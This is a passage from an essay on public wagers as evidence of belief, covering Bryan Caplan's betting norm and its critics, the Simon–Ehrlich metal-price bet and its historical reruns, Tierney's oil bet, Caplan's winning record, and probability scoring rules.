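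Cowen sometimes put the objection more bluntly, asking why anyone with such foresight doesn't run a successful hedge fund. On Econlib (2021), Caplan imagined someone predicting that unemployment would fall to 4% by January 2022. If share prices already reflected that fall, buying shares would bring no special profit, but a bet with someone who doubted the prediction still would. A reader objected that a forecaster who merely agrees with the market has no insight and has only found a sucker. But that forecaster still has good reason to accept the bet if he believes his prediction, so Caplan's argument is stronger on this point. To show that people who refuse are weasels, however, he would also have to show that their expected winnings outweigh all the drawbacks of betting.

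### Betting against your own view

Noah Smith had given Caplan's opponents their most technical argument two months earlier, in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013). Brad DeLong, an economist at Berkeley, had given Smith 50:1 odds against US inflation rising above 5% by July 2015, with Smith risking one pizza dinner to win 50. By itself, the bet implies that Smith put the chance of high inflation at at least 1 in 51, or about 2%. But Smith had also bet Patrick Chovanec that inflation would stay below 5%, risking 25 dinners to win one. If inflation rose above 5%, Smith would come out 25 dinners ahead, and if it didn't, he would break even. He could therefore accept both bets whatever he thought about inflation.

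The arrangement may have been less safe than Smith thought. *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!* (DeLong, 2014) gives the exact terms, under which DeLong would pay only if unemployment also averaged at least 6% over the same year. Unless Chovanec had agreed to the same condition, Smith could have lost both bets in a year of high inflation and low unemployment.

Smith's general point is that a bet can offset another risk, which gives people a reason to refuse bets on their own views and even to accept bets against them. Suppose Dana, a builder, earns $80,000 in a normal year and $40,000 in a recession. She puts the chance of a recession next year at 40% and says publicly that there probably won't be one. An extra dollar is worth twice as much to her when her income is half as large, which economists represent by assuming that she maximises the average logarithm of her income.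 Someone then offers her either side of a $5,000 bet at even odds.

| Dana's choice | Income in a recession (40%) | Income otherwise (60%) | Expected income | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bet | $40,000 | $80,000 | $64,000 | 11.013 |
| Bet on no recession | $35,000 | $85,000 | $65,000 | 10.995 |
| Bet on a recession | $45,000 | $75,000 | $63,000 | 11.021 |

Dana expects to make $1,000 by betting on her stated view, but she refuses because she would lose the bet in a recession, when she would most need the money. She accepts a bet on a recession, even though she expects to lose $1,000, because it works as a kind of insurance. Anyone who saw these choices would wrongly conclude that she thought a recession at least 50% likely and had been misleading the public.

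People can hedge against disappointment too. Smith said he might bet on Sarah Palin, the Republican politician, winning the presidency, because the money would console him if she did. A reader of *[LINK] Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* cited the physicist Stephen Hawking, who bet against the existence of black holes. If black holes turned out not to exist, Hawking would have wasted years of work but won the bet.

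Tabarrok replied that most personal bets are hard to offset, but election bets are an exception. An Econlib reader showed how Caplan could hedge a bet that would cost him $50 if the Republican senator Ted Cruz won. Cruz's chance on the betting market was 14%, so $8.14 would buy a contract paying $58.14 if he won, enough to cover the lost bet and the price of the contract. If Cruz lost, Caplan would keep $41.86 of his winnings. The reader noted that the market seemed to be closed to Americans.

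Hedging explains refusals of large bets better than refusals of small ones. A $100 win would replace only 0.25% of the income Dana loses in a recession, and most challengers offer bets of about that size. Dourado accepted Smith's logic but thought the expected winnings should often outweigh such drawbacks, so observers can still learn something from a refusal.

### Whether small stakes mean anything

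A different problem is that most bets are small. A reader told Caplan that a couple of hundred dollars is nothing to an upper-middle-class academic, and that bets of $25,000 or more would be convincing. Another reader later mocked Caplan for a five-year, $100 bet, saying it risked "one family dinner every half-decade".

Caplan replied on Econlib (2010) that if $100 really were nothing, he would have no trouble finding opponents, but he estimated that stakes of this size deterred more than 95% of the people who disagreed with him. His reasons were that bettors also risk their reputation and bragging rights, and that many people are married to someone who thinks betting is irresponsible and losing is stupid.

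This is a good defence of small bets, but it weakens Caplan's case against those who refuse them. Somebody who declines because his wife would be annoyed may be sincere. One reader suggested imagining the same offer with a $1 stake. Many people would still say no because betting doesn't interest them, so their refusal wouldn't show how confident they are. Another reader worked on a trading floor where well-paid colleagues bet as little as a quarter, and one trader taped the quarters he won above his desk. Small stakes can therefore matter, at least to people who enjoy betting.

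Caplan himself once listed several explanations for why people who say they are sure of an election result still hesitate to give odds of 100:1. His favourite was that the offer makes them admit, temporarily, that they know less than they like to believe. But he also allowed that they might be holding out for better odds, might treat 1:1 as the default because it saves haggling, or might think that only even odds are fair. Someone who refused for any of the last three reasons could believe everything he had said.

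### People who would rather not bet

Scott Sumner's December 2024 Econlib post gives the fullest account of reasons other than doubt for refusing to bet. Sumner hates aggravation and feels bad if he wins $50 from a friend. Large bets would involve money that also belongs to his wife. He also expects that if he won a bet against someone famous, the trolls among his readers would pester him with more challenges.

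Before the 2024 election, Sumner wrote that Donald Trump had a 75% chance of winning and a 50% chance of winning the popular vote. He recalled betting markets putting the chances at about 60% to 65% for the election and 25% to 30% for the popular vote. By his own estimates, a $100 bet on Trump would have earned him an average of $15 to $25 on the election, or $67 to $100 on the popular vote. He didn't bet because he didn't want the bother of opening an account. Trump won both, but Sumner's forecasts would have been just as specific and easy to check if Trump had lost.

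Sumner also objected on principle. He thinks that economics is mostly about choosing good policies, and that betting encourages the mistaken idea that economics is about prediction. He does not claim to be good at forecasting large swings in national spending, for example, but he believes he knows how to prevent them.

Others refuse on religious grounds. Jeff Kaufman, a blogger who grew up as a Quaker, wrote in *Accepting Betting* (2013) that when people tried to turn a disagreement into a bet, he used to say "I don't bet". Quaker guides object to taking money without giving something of equal value in return. During the July 2013 exchange, Kaufman decided that this objection doesn't apply to bets that produce useful predictions, and he began to allow himself those, though his confidence in his opinions had not changed.

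Hanson, on the other side of the argument, had reached a similar conclusion about etiquette. He wrote in Overcoming Bias that offering a bet can make someone look bad. For example, it can seem hostile or impulsive, or appear to favour whoever has more money. He admitted that he should have done this analysis much earlier, and suspected that his enthusiasm for betting had stopped him. People can also decline for other ordinary reasons, such as gambling laws or the risk to a public figure's reputation, and someone who expects the world to end soon may prefer to borrow money instead.

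The best reply to these arguments came from an Econlib reader who signed as James. He argued that people who aren't confident enough to risk a small sum on a claim shouldn't be confident enough to demand policies that restrict everyone else's freedom. This is a strong argument against people who plead risk aversion, but less so against Sumner, who objected to the bother of betting, or against a Quaker who would refuse to bet that the sun will rise.

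### Better-informed opponents and loaded terms

Cowen also warned in his 2009 post that a person who offers a bet may have private information, as Anna suspected of Ben when he offered to bet on the tram line. A reader of Caplan's 2021 post lost three or four bets to his brother as a teenager, on matters of fact he had felt certain about. He lost less than $10 in total and learned that when his brother was willing to bet, his brother was probably right.

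Suppose a commentator thinks an event is 80% likely, or 4:1 in its favour, and a stranger offers to bet against it at even odds. If strangers are four times as likely to make such an offer when the event won't happen as when it will, her odds should drop to 1:1, a probability of 50%. She then no longer expects to gain from the bet and is right to refuse it.

Under Caplan's oath, she can say that the offer has changed her mind. It is reasonable to decline a bet for fear that the other person knows more, but that fear doesn't justify continuing to say 80%.

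Loaded terms, by contrast, give her no reason to change her original claim. In the comments on Caplan (2009), the economist Barkley Rosser complained that the terms of Mankiw's offer were loaded. He argued that Krugman could reasonably believe the government's stimulus spending would work even if growth fell short of optimistic official forecasts, so Krugman was right to ignore a bet on those forecasts. Another reader answered that the two men had been arguing about those very forecasts. A third said that Krugman could have proposed a different measure, since finding terms that both sides accept is part of arranging a bet.

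Sometimes no simple measure can test a belief. In 2013 Caplan was urging Keynesians, who believe that government spending can raise output in a slump, to bet on their theory. Facts and Other Stubborn Things' *The problem with betting on theory* (2013) objected that if detailed statistical studies struggle to separate rival theories, a bet on a headline figure is unlikely to do so. For instance, governments often spend more because the economy is weak, so spending can rise while output falls even if the theory is correct. A Keynesian would therefore have good reason to refuse a bet that the two will rise together.

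### Whether betting improves talk

Cowen argued that betting makes debate worse, which none of these reasons for refusing shows. He made the argument in early 2016, after losing a bet to Caplan about US unemployment. He complained that betting locks people into positions, makes them root for an outcome and turns the result into a contest for status. One reader suspected he was just bitter about losing, though Cowen had been arguing against the norm for seven years. Caplan replied that betting locks people in only by making them state their position clearly. Another reader thought this reply dismissed the problem too easily, because people already find it hard to abandon a public position, and a bet makes changing their mind feel like losing.

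Kaufman described some evidence from *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2013), which asked 795 people questions such as what share of the combined vote Barack Obama had won against John McCain in 2008. Republicans gave an average of 55.3% and Democrats 56.5%. When correct answers improved people's chances of winning a $200 gift card, the gap between the parties narrowed considerably, but the average error across all the questions stayed the same. Nobody in the experiment could lose money or reputation, so a public bet might have a larger effect.

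That result is consistent with Tabarrok's weaker claim that betting improves talk, at least by reducing exaggeration. Caplan's stronger claim about people who refuse does not hold, because Dana, Sumner and the young Kaufman all had reasons to decline that were compatible with believing what they said. So does anyone who suspects that a challenger knows more or has chosen terms that favor the challenger. A refusal counts most against people who claim near-certainty, turn down a small bet at generous odds, propose no terms of their own and keep repeating the claim. These objections do not refute Tabarrok's claim, because a challenge can make people more precise even if they never bet. Cowen's worry about a tax on ideas is a more serious objection to it. If people stopped airing half-formed ideas, they would make fewer mistakes, but some of those ideas would have been right, and nobody in the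 exchange could measure that loss.

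## The Simon–Ehrlich wager and what it settled

The best-known public bet is the one the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich made in 1980 on the prices of five metals. Simon won, and both Hanson and Caplan have cited it in arguing for betting. In Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), a friend of Ehrlich's, writing after his death in March 2026, complains that virtually every obituary mentioned the bet.

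### The dispute and the terms

Ehrlich taught at Stanford and became famous with *The Population Bomb* (1968), which sold over two million copies. He argued that the world's population was outgrowing its food and other resources and predicted large famines. Simon, at the University of Maryland, agreed that a growing population could make a material scarce and expensive for a while. But he thought high prices would lead people to use less of it, look for new supplies, invent substitutes and recycle, which would eventually make it cheaper than before.

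Simon found it hard to get attention for good news, so he turned to betting. Ehrlich had once said he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in 2000. In the journal *Social Science Quarterly*, Simon offered to take that bet. As a more realistic alternative, he offered to bet $10,000 that raw materials would not get more expensive in the long run, provided governments did not control their prices. Ehrlich could choose the materials and any date more than a year away.

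Ehrlich accepted with John Harte and John Holdren, two colleagues at Berkeley who worked on natural resources. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a term of ten years from September 29, 1980. WFDD, a public radio station, explained that these metals go into electronics, cars and buildings, so a larger population should need more of them. Simon then cut the bet to $1,000, saying that the principle mattered more than the amount, and the other three complained. According to HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight?*, by Pooley and Tupy, the contract also would have cancelled the bet if the United States was at war when the term ended.

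### How the payment worked

Nobody bought any metal. On paper, Ehrlich's group bought $200 worth of each metal at 1980 prices, which made a basket worth $1,000. Ten years later, the two sides compared the cost of the same quantities with what the basket would have cost if its price had simply kept up with inflation. In 1990 dollars, the rule was

payment to Simon = $1,000 × (consumer prices in 1990 ÷ consumer prices in 1980) − cost of the same metals in 1990

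If the answer was negative, Simon would pay that amount to Ehrlich's group.

Tin, for example, cost $8.72 a pound in 1980, so $200 bought about 23 pounds. Consumer prices rose by about 58% over the decade, so that tin would have cost about $316 in 1990 if its price had kept pace with inflation. But the price had fallen to $3.88 a pound, so the tin cost $89, and Ehrlich's group owed Simon the difference of about $227.

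All five metals became cheaper after adjusting for inflation, and in October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Weeks writes in a review of *The Bet*, Paul Sabin's history of the dispute, that Ehrlich enclosed a sheet of metal prices but no note. Pooley and Tupy put the fall in the basket's inflation-adjusted price at 36%, not the 58% that the payment might suggest. Their figure is consistent with a payment in 1990 dollars, since the original $1,000 was worth about $1,580 by then, and 36% of that is about $570. The basket's cash price was therefore almost the same in 1990 as in 1980, and Simon won because nearly everything else had become more expensive.

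Under this rule, neither side had a fixed stake. Ehrlich's group could lose at most the basket's initial value of $1,000, because prices cannot fall below zero, but Simon's possible loss had no limit. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) therefore treats the bet as a short sale, in which an investor sells borrowed assets and loses money if their price rises. The bet also has no single break-even probability, because the payment depends on how far prices move. Suppose someone thought the basket had a 70% chance of falling by 20% and a 30% chance of doubling. They would expect Simon to win but still take Ehrlich's side, because their average gain would be 0.3 × $1,000 − 0.7 × $200 = $160.

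Losing did not change Ehrlich's mind at the time. He said the bet meant nothing and compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports, as he passes the tenth floor, that all is well so far. Donella Meadows (1991), an environmental writer, compared this with a bet that an environmental skeptic had lost. The climate scientist James Hansen had bet Hugh Ellsaesser $100 that 1990, 1991 or 1992 would be the warmest year on record by three measures. Hansen won within six months, and Ellsaesser said that Hansen had been lucky and that his own opinion had not changed. Ehrlich eventually conceded to the friend who wrote the *Legal Planet* piece that in 1980 he had not known enough economics to see how markets could drive metal prices down.

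### The same bet in other decades

Hanson thought that almost anyone who had bet as Simon did in the previous two centuries would have won. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) found otherwise for the twentieth century. It reran the bet from every possible starting year, using inflation-adjusted prices of the same five metals from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the ten-year bets, with an average gain of 12.8%. The actual decade, 1980 to 1990, was one of his 15 worst.

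Pooley and Tupy extended the data to 2019 and divided each metal's price by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers, which gives the working time needed to buy it. By that measure, Simon wins slightly more than half the time, and far more often excluding the bets that the war clause would have cancelled.

| Rerun | Bets | Prices compared with | Ehrlich wins | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
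| Kiel and colleagues, 10 years | 99 | Consumer prices | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues, 25 years | 84 | Consumer prices | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| HumanProgress, 10 years | 110 | Hourly pay | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| HumanProgress, 10 years, no war years | 73 | Hourly pay | 30.1% | 69.9% |

Both of Pooley and Tupy's changes help Simon. They adjust metal prices for wages instead of the consumer prices used in the original contract. Wages rose much faster over the century, so a metal could get more expensive compared with other goods and still take less work to buy. They also apply the contract's war clause broadly, counting the War on Terror as a war. That appears to exclude the bet from 1998 to 2008, which was Ehrlich's best in the data that Kiel and her colleagues used.

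Kiel and her colleagues' figures are also weaker evidence for Ehrlich than they look. Their 99 bets overlap, and the period contains only ten full decades that don't overlap. Ten tosses of a fair coin split six to four or more unevenly about three-quarters of the time. An earlier count by McClintick and Emmett, which Kiel and her colleagues cite, gave Simon five of the century's ten decades. Hannah Ritchie found a similar split when she scored each metal separately by decade in Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025).

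Ritchie nevertheless sides with Simon about the long run. After inflation, the metals cost about as much today as in 1900, apart from chromium, which has tended to be more expensive in recent decades. Prices have stayed level even though the world produces 40 times as much copper a year as it did then, and 250 times as much nickel. She points out that both men had made claims about the long run but bet on a period short enough for wars, recessions and oil prices to determine the result. Meadows made a similar point soon after the bet ended. He noted that the 1979 oil shock had pushed metal prices to a peak just before the bet began.

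Pooley and Tupy's own figures show that luck plays a large part in a ten-year bet. Measured in working time, the basket became 87% cheaper between 1900 and 2019, an average fall of about 16% per decade, yet Simon would have won only 54% of the ten-year bets.

An observer should therefore have learned little from the result. Suppose metal prices fall in six decades out of ten if Simon is right about the long run, and in four out of ten if Ehrlich is. Someone who initially gave each man a 50% chance of being right should raise Simon's to 60% after seeing him win.

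Simon could have made the test more reliable by including more materials. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2022) reports that Emmett and Grabowski think he should have bet on as many resources as possible, because a few metals can easily rise in price by chance while most prices fall. Instead, he let his opponents choose the materials. He knew this was riskier, and according to Econlib's *A Longer-Term Simon-Ehrlich Bet*, he always admitted that he might lose.

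### Metals in place of famine

A longer bet on more metals would still have left out food, which worried Ehrlich most. Ritchie finds it puzzling that Ehrlich agreed to bet on metals at all, since so much of his work was about food. The evidence against his predictions of mass famine is that the famines did not happen and food supply per person went up, and metal prices add little to it.

The metal prices could also have been misleading. If the two men had made their bet in 1998, Ehrlich would have won by a wide margin in 2008, even though the world would have been no closer to the famines he had predicted. His remark about England was at least a prediction of collapse, and anyone could have checked it in 2000.

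Some of Ehrlich's defenders think prices are a poor measure even of scarcity. Meadows reported the argument that governments, cartels and speculators move prices long before a resource runs out, and that Ehrlich should have bet on something physical, such as the quality of mined ore. She added that such figures were hard to find. A contributor to Cato Unbound argues that commodity prices reflect investors' beliefs more than long-term physical scarcity. He accepts that Ehrlich was wrong about shortages and famines, but thinks the problem now is the damage that resource use causes.

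### The bet Simon declined

In May 1995, Simon used the *San Francisco Chronicle* to challenge environmentalists to another bet, this time on "any trend pertaining to material human welfare". Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider replied within days. According to The Scientist's *Notebook*, they offered to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends getting worse over ten years.

Econlib (2008) reprinted their list, with their reasons for including each trend. They predicted higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and more sulphur dioxide pollution in Asia. They also predicted less cropland, firewood and ocean fish per person, fewer species, more deaths from AIDS, lower sperm counts, and a wider gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

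Simon refused the bet. He compared himself to someone who predicts that athletes will perform better at the next Olympics, but whose opponents will bet only on the weather or the state of the track. He wanted to bet on direct measures of welfare, such as life expectancy and food supply. Schneider replied that Simon had claimed every measure of "material and environmental welfare" was improving, but then refused to bet on the ozone layer, as if its decline harmed no one.

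In *Care to Wager Again?*, Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021) found that by 2004 Ehrlich and Schneider would have won 11 of the 15 bets and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. On more recent data, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won nine and Simon three, again with three uncertain. AIDS deaths, for example, rose as Ehrlich and Schneider had predicted but then fell steeply. Simon would have won on nearly all the measures he preferred; of these, only skin cancer rates got worse. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004, and people ate more fish if farmed fish are counted.

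Each side had therefore proposed terms on which it would probably have won, and some of the 15 trends could not have tested their disagreement because Simon expected them too. People burn less firewood as they get richer and need less cropland each as harvests improve, so he expected both figures to fall. Caplan is usually harsh on people who refuse bets, but in Bet On It's *Truth Serum* he defends Simon because anyone can offer terms so lopsided that no sensible opponent would accept. He also notes that the list lacks Ehrlich's usual exaggeration, and takes this as proof that even the prospect of a bet makes people more reasonable. The list is more careful than *The Population Bomb*, but Ehrlich and Schneider had also replaced predictions of disaster with ones that were likely to win, so the bets would not have tested the claims that had made Ehrlich famous.

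Schneider's complaint still has some merit. Carbon dioxide and species loss are fair tests of a claim about environmental welfare, and Simon could have kept to Caplan's oath by withdrawing that claim. The *Legal Planet* piece argues that Ehrlich was "ultimately right", because clean air and a stable climate are public goods that nobody buys or sells, so no market price reflects their loss. That is a good reason to doubt that Simon's argument about metals extends to the climate, but it does not make Ehrlich's earlier predictions about food any more accurate.

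Simon lost a later bet. In 1996 he bet David South, a forestry professor at Auburn University, $1,000 that the inflation-adjusted price of timber would fall over five years. He conceded and paid in 1997, about four years early, and prices stayed above their 1996 level.

### Tierney's oil bet

Later bettors on catastrophe, including some who bet on AI, followed the 1980 wager in announcing their terms, choosing a measurable proxy for the disaster and fixing a date. John Tierney, a *New York Times* columnist and a friend of Simon's, copied it deliberately. In 2005 Matthew Simmons, a Houston investment banker who expected world oil production to decline soon, predicted that the price of oil would more than triple from about $65 a barrel. He bet Tierney $5,000 at even odds that it would average at least $200 over 2010, in 2005 dollars. Simon had died in 1998, and his widow, Rita Simon, took half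 of Tierney's side.

Tierney described the outcome of the bet in his column *Economic Optimism?* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2010). Oil reached $145 in the summer of 2008, fell below $50 that autumn and averaged just under $80 in 2010, or about $71 in 2005 dollars. Simmons had died in August 2010, but his colleagues checked the figures and agreed to pay.

Simmons's forecast of $200 a barrel was badly wrong, but the bet could not show whether oil was getting scarcer. Under the rule of the 1980 Simon–Ehrlich bet, which paid out the change in price after inflation, he would have won roughly $90 from Tierney, because $1,000 of oil bought at $65 a barrel would have gained about 9%. A friend of Simmons's said that he had made "a bet too far" but had been right that the era of cheap oil was over.

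The economist James Hamilton doubted from the start that the bet showed much conviction. In Econbrowser's *The PR of PO* (2005), he noted that Simmons could have paid $5,800 for an option to buy 1,000 barrels at $70 each in December 2010. At $200 a barrel the option would have paid $130,000, while Simmons could win only $5,800 by betting the same money with Tierney. An oil option depends on little except the price of oil, so Caplan's usual reply to people who point to investments, that a portfolio mixes too many questions together, does not apply. The option would still have paid $10,000 at $80 a barrel, so Simmons could have made money even if he was wrong about $200. Hamilton concluded that Simmons wanted publicity. Some of Hamilton's readers replied that Simmons had already staked his career on expensive oil, and one worried that if Simmons lost, people would treat the result as proof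 that resources never run out.

Tierney drew almost that lesson, writing that people can usually make money by betting against predictions of doom. Philip Yam, an editor at *Scientific American*, objected in the magazine's *In defense of doom and gloom in an oil-price bet* (2010) that a small chance of running short of oil could still justify preparing for it. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 5% chance of happening should expect to lose 19 of 20 such bets at even odds, but may still be right to want precautions.

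## What a long betting record shows about forecasting skill

An observer could learn little from Simon's single win, and Caplan (2017) agrees that most individual bets are weak evidence. He compares a bet to a tennis match, which the weaker player sometimes wins. He thinks a betting record is more like a ranking, because people who keep beating all challengers "do so by skill, not luck". By then he had won 14 bets out of 14.

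Caplan's inventory of April 2016 lists nine wins, no losses and 13 open bets. He reached 20 wins on January 1, 2020, and reported a 21st later that year, after a friend conceded a bet about the Democratic politician Elizabeth Warren. In April 2023 he gave his record as 23 out of 23 in The Guardian's *This economist won every bet he made on the future* (2023), although Barnett had counted 24 a few weeks earlier in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. In April 2026 Caplan announced a new bet on human extinction in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). He will very probably lose two of his open bets, one on AI and one on the climate, but neither is due before 2029.

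The terms vary a great deal. Caplan won all six of these bets:

| Year made | Caplan wins if | Stakes (Caplan : opponent) | Caplan's break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | No EU member with over 10 million people officially leaves before 2020 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 2008 | Petrol costs at most $3.00 a gallon, in 2008 dollars, in early January 2018 | 1:1 | 50% |
| 2010 | US unemployment falls below 8% in any month by June 2015 | 1:1 | 50% |
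| 2013 | US inflation does not exceed 5% before the end of 2015 | 100:3 | 97% |
| 2013 | US unemployment falls below 5% before September 2033 | 1:10 | 9% |
| 2016 | Hillary Clinton does not become president | 1:2 | 33% |

### The European Union bet

Of all his bets, Caplan came closest to losing the one on the European Union. The commentator Mark Steyn had written that a forecast of the EU's collapse by 2020 was "rather cautious". In April 2008 Caplan offered to bet him $100 at even odds that no large member would officially withdraw before January 1, 2020. Steyn accepted and suggested raising the stakes to $1,000. In *Euro Bet II x3*, Caplan (2008) declined because he thought his wife would be angry if he started making thousand-dollar bets. David Henderson, an economist who blogged alongside Caplan, also bet against him.

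After Britain voted to leave in June 2016, Steyn seemed to declare victory. Caplan (2016) now expected to lose, but said he would pay only when Parliament voted for unilateral exit or the EU removed Britain. One reader accused him of trying to "chisel". Henderson, who stood to collect $100, agreed that Caplan had not lost yet. By November Caplan was saying on Econlib that he would pay when Britain officially left "and not a minute before". That was stricter than his June condition, but it matched the original terms.

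Britain left the EU on January 31, 2020, a month too late for Steyn to win the bet. In Caplan's *Steyn on Our EU Bet*, Steyn conceded that Caplan had won "fair and square". In *I Win My EU Bet*, Caplan (2020) admitted that he "clearly got lucky". He also thought Henderson had been unlucky, since Henderson had never predicted a collapse and had bet only because the terms looked generous.

If Britain had left five weeks earlier, Caplan would have lost to Steyn, even though the EU had not come close to collapsing. But his record would still have been hard to explain by luck. Someone who bet by tossing a coin would win 20 bets out of 20 about once in a million attempts, and at least 19 about once in 50,000.

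Caplan found the last two years of the bet unpleasant because he spent so much time wondering whether he could save his perfect record. One reader told him that a bettor who never loses is passing up too many opportunities, and that 50 wins and 10 losses would be better than 20 wins and none. At $100 a bet and even odds, the first bettor would earn $4,000 and the second $2,000. A bettor protecting a perfect record has a reason to refuse bets he thinks he has a 70% chance of winning. Refusing them makes his record look better, but the record then covers fewer of the questions on which his judgement might fail.

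### The chance of twenty straight wins

If a bettor has the same chance p of winning each bet, and the results are independent, the chance of winning n bets in a row is pⁿ.

| Chance of winning each bet | 20 wins in a row | 24 wins in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 0.000006% |
| 70% | 0.08% | 0.02% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 12% | 8% |
| 95% | 36% | 29% |

Scott Sumner started from the top row when he discussed the record on Econlib in January 2020. He acknowledged that not every bet was at even odds, but thought the average was close enough to make 20 straight wins extraordinary. He also thought luck was a less likely explanation than it would be for an investor who beat the market for 20 years. America has tens of millions of investors, so a few dozen might do that by chance, but very few public intellectuals have made 20 bets on politics and economics and reported the results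 online.

Sumner would have taken Caplan's side in most of the 20 bets and guessed that he himself would have won about 16. An 80% chance on each bet would give a 1.2% chance of winning all 20. A less impressed reader of Caplan's blog put the chance at 65% to 75% per bet, which makes the streak even less likely. If the bets were independent, any bettor whose average chance was below 86% would have won all 20 less than 5% of the time, so Caplan was either quite lucky or making very safe bets.

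The calculation overstates the evidence somewhat because the bets were not fully independent. Caplan won two bets against high US inflation in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, and two more because unemployment fell as the economy recovered. He also won several bets at once when the 2016 election was decided. If he had misjudged the recovery, he might have lost several bets together.

How much a winning record shows about skill also depends on the odds. Suppose someone makes 20 bets like the one on inflation, risking $100 each time to win $3, and knows no more than the odds imply. He has a 55% chance of winning them all and should expect no profit, so a perfect record at those odds would be unremarkable. Most of Caplan's bets were at even odds, where a long run of wins shows that he judged the questions better than his opponents did.

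### Choosing opponents and questions

Caplan's opponents may not have been hard to beat. In reply to Sumner, the political writer Richard Hanania argued that even-odds wins are impressive against a market or an expert consensus, but less so against "the dumbest predictions out there". Sumner conceded that a smart bettor would win all 20 bets far more often than once in a million attempts. Two other readers accused Caplan of "bum-hunting", a poker term for seeking out weak opponents.

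In Caplan's bet against Ted Cruz's nomination, for example, Steve Pearlstein took the other side at even odds. A reader of Caplan (2016) asked why anyone smart would accept even odds when a prediction market offered about 10 to 1. Even going by the 14% price in the earlier hedging example, Caplan had an 86% chance of winning. Anyone could have looked up that price and found the same bet attractive, if they could find someone willing to accept even odds. A person who made 20 such bets would have a 5% chance of winning them all without knowing anything about politics.

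Sumner had suggested a similar explanation in 2016, that Caplan almost always takes the side a betting market would take if one existed. In *Why I Win*, Caplan (2016) called this circular because it does not explain how he guesses the market's view when there is no market. He instead credited his habit of starting from long-run averages and treating the latest news as a distraction. Before betting Cowen that unemployment would fall, for instance, he looked at all the data since 1948. He also credited his habit of looking for people who take exaggerations literally.

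The second habit led Caplan to his opponent for the euro bet. In *Euro Bet*, Caplan (2007) recalls that Jeremy Rabkin of Cornell assured him at a conference that the euro could not last. Caplan argued that somebody so certain should give him odds, but Rabkin would agree only to an even bet. Steyn's bet with Caplan was also weaker than his original claim. He had predicted the collapse of the whole EU, but under the agreed terms he would win if one large country left. People who bet with Caplan have often bet on a much weaker claim than the one they first made, and they have still lost.

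This supports a narrower claim than the one about tennis rankings. Tennis players earn their rankings in tournaments that other good players enter, so they cannot choose to face only weak opponents, whereas Caplan decides whom to challenge and which offers to accept. A reader of *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* pointed out that Caplan has never said how many bets he has turned down. His record is good evidence that he recognises exaggeration, but weaker evidence that he would beat careful people on questions others chose.

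Some of Caplan's opponents were careful people, though. In July 2008, when petrol cost $4.06 a gallon, he bet Cowen and David Balan that it would cost no more than $3.00 in early 2018, after adjusting for inflation. Inflation over the period was 13.9%, so he needed a price of about $3.42 or less (Caplan, 2018, *I Win My Long-Run Gas Price Bet*). Caplan won, but Sumner thought he might have lost without the shale oil boom. According to one reader who remembered the bet, Caplan had reasoned that petrol prices tend to return to their long-run trend after a spike.

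Two other economists have lost to Caplan more than once or admitted to a run of losses. One is Henderson, who lost bets on the EU and on college enrolment. In the enrolment bet, Caplan staked $100 at even odds that the share of Americans aged 18 to 24 at four-year colleges would fall by no more than a tenth between 2009 and 2019. He needed it to stay at or above 26.7%, and it rose from 29.6% to 30.4%. In *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan*, Henderson (2022) wrote that he had lost "spectacularly". Both losses count the same in a tally of wins, but he missed winning the EU bet by a month and was wrong about the direction of change in enrolment.

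John Quiggin, an Australian economist, bet Caplan $100 that average unemployment in 15 European countries would not exceed the American rate by 1.5 percentage points or more over the decade from 2009. After losing, he said he had "lost a couple of bets of this kind". In Caplan's *Quiggin on Our European Unemployment Bet*, Quiggin attributes the loss to his failure to foresee European austerity and the errors of Jean-Claude Trichet, who ran the European Central Bank. That may be an excuse, but it is also a reasonable point about bets as proxies for broader disagreements. Caplan could have been wrong about how labour laws affect unemployment and still have won because of bad monetary policy.

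Caplan's defenders think these qualifications can go too far. Commenting on Caplan's 2017 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky warned other readers against "being too smart to see the bloody obvious", which he took to be that Caplan wins a lot of bets and that this means something. Anyone who would bet against Caplan at even odds should certainly check their reasoning first. It is harder to say whether they should trust him on a new subject.

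### Counting wins and scoring probabilities

A win count can also rank people in the wrong order. Suppose Carla makes 20 bets of $10 on long shots that each pay $100 and have a 20% chance of winning. She can expect to win four, lose 16 and make $240. Dev makes 20 bets like Caplan's on inflation, wins them all and collects $60. Carla is better at finding favourable odds, even though she loses most of her bets.

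Scoring rules, like the one in the football contest, grade stated probabilities instead. That contest used a version of the Brier score, which is based on squared error. The log score uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose Emma and Farid each forecast ten elections and name eight winners correctly. Emma was 80% confident every time and Farid 99%. Lower numbers are better here:

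| Forecaster | Correct | Average squared error | Average log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emma, always 80% | 8 of 10 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Farid, always 99% | 8 of 10 | 0.196 | 0.93 |
| Someone who always says 50% | no picks | 0.250 | 0.69 |

Emma and Farid won equally often, but Emma scores better because her confidence matched her results. By the log score, Farid did worse than someone who knew nothing. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) defends this severity by comparing forecasts to bets. A gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome goes bankrupt, and the log score likewise gives an unlimited penalty to a forecaster who assigns 0% to something that happens. If a gambler sizes his bets optimally, his money grows by a factor whose logarithm is the difference between his log score and the bookmaker's.

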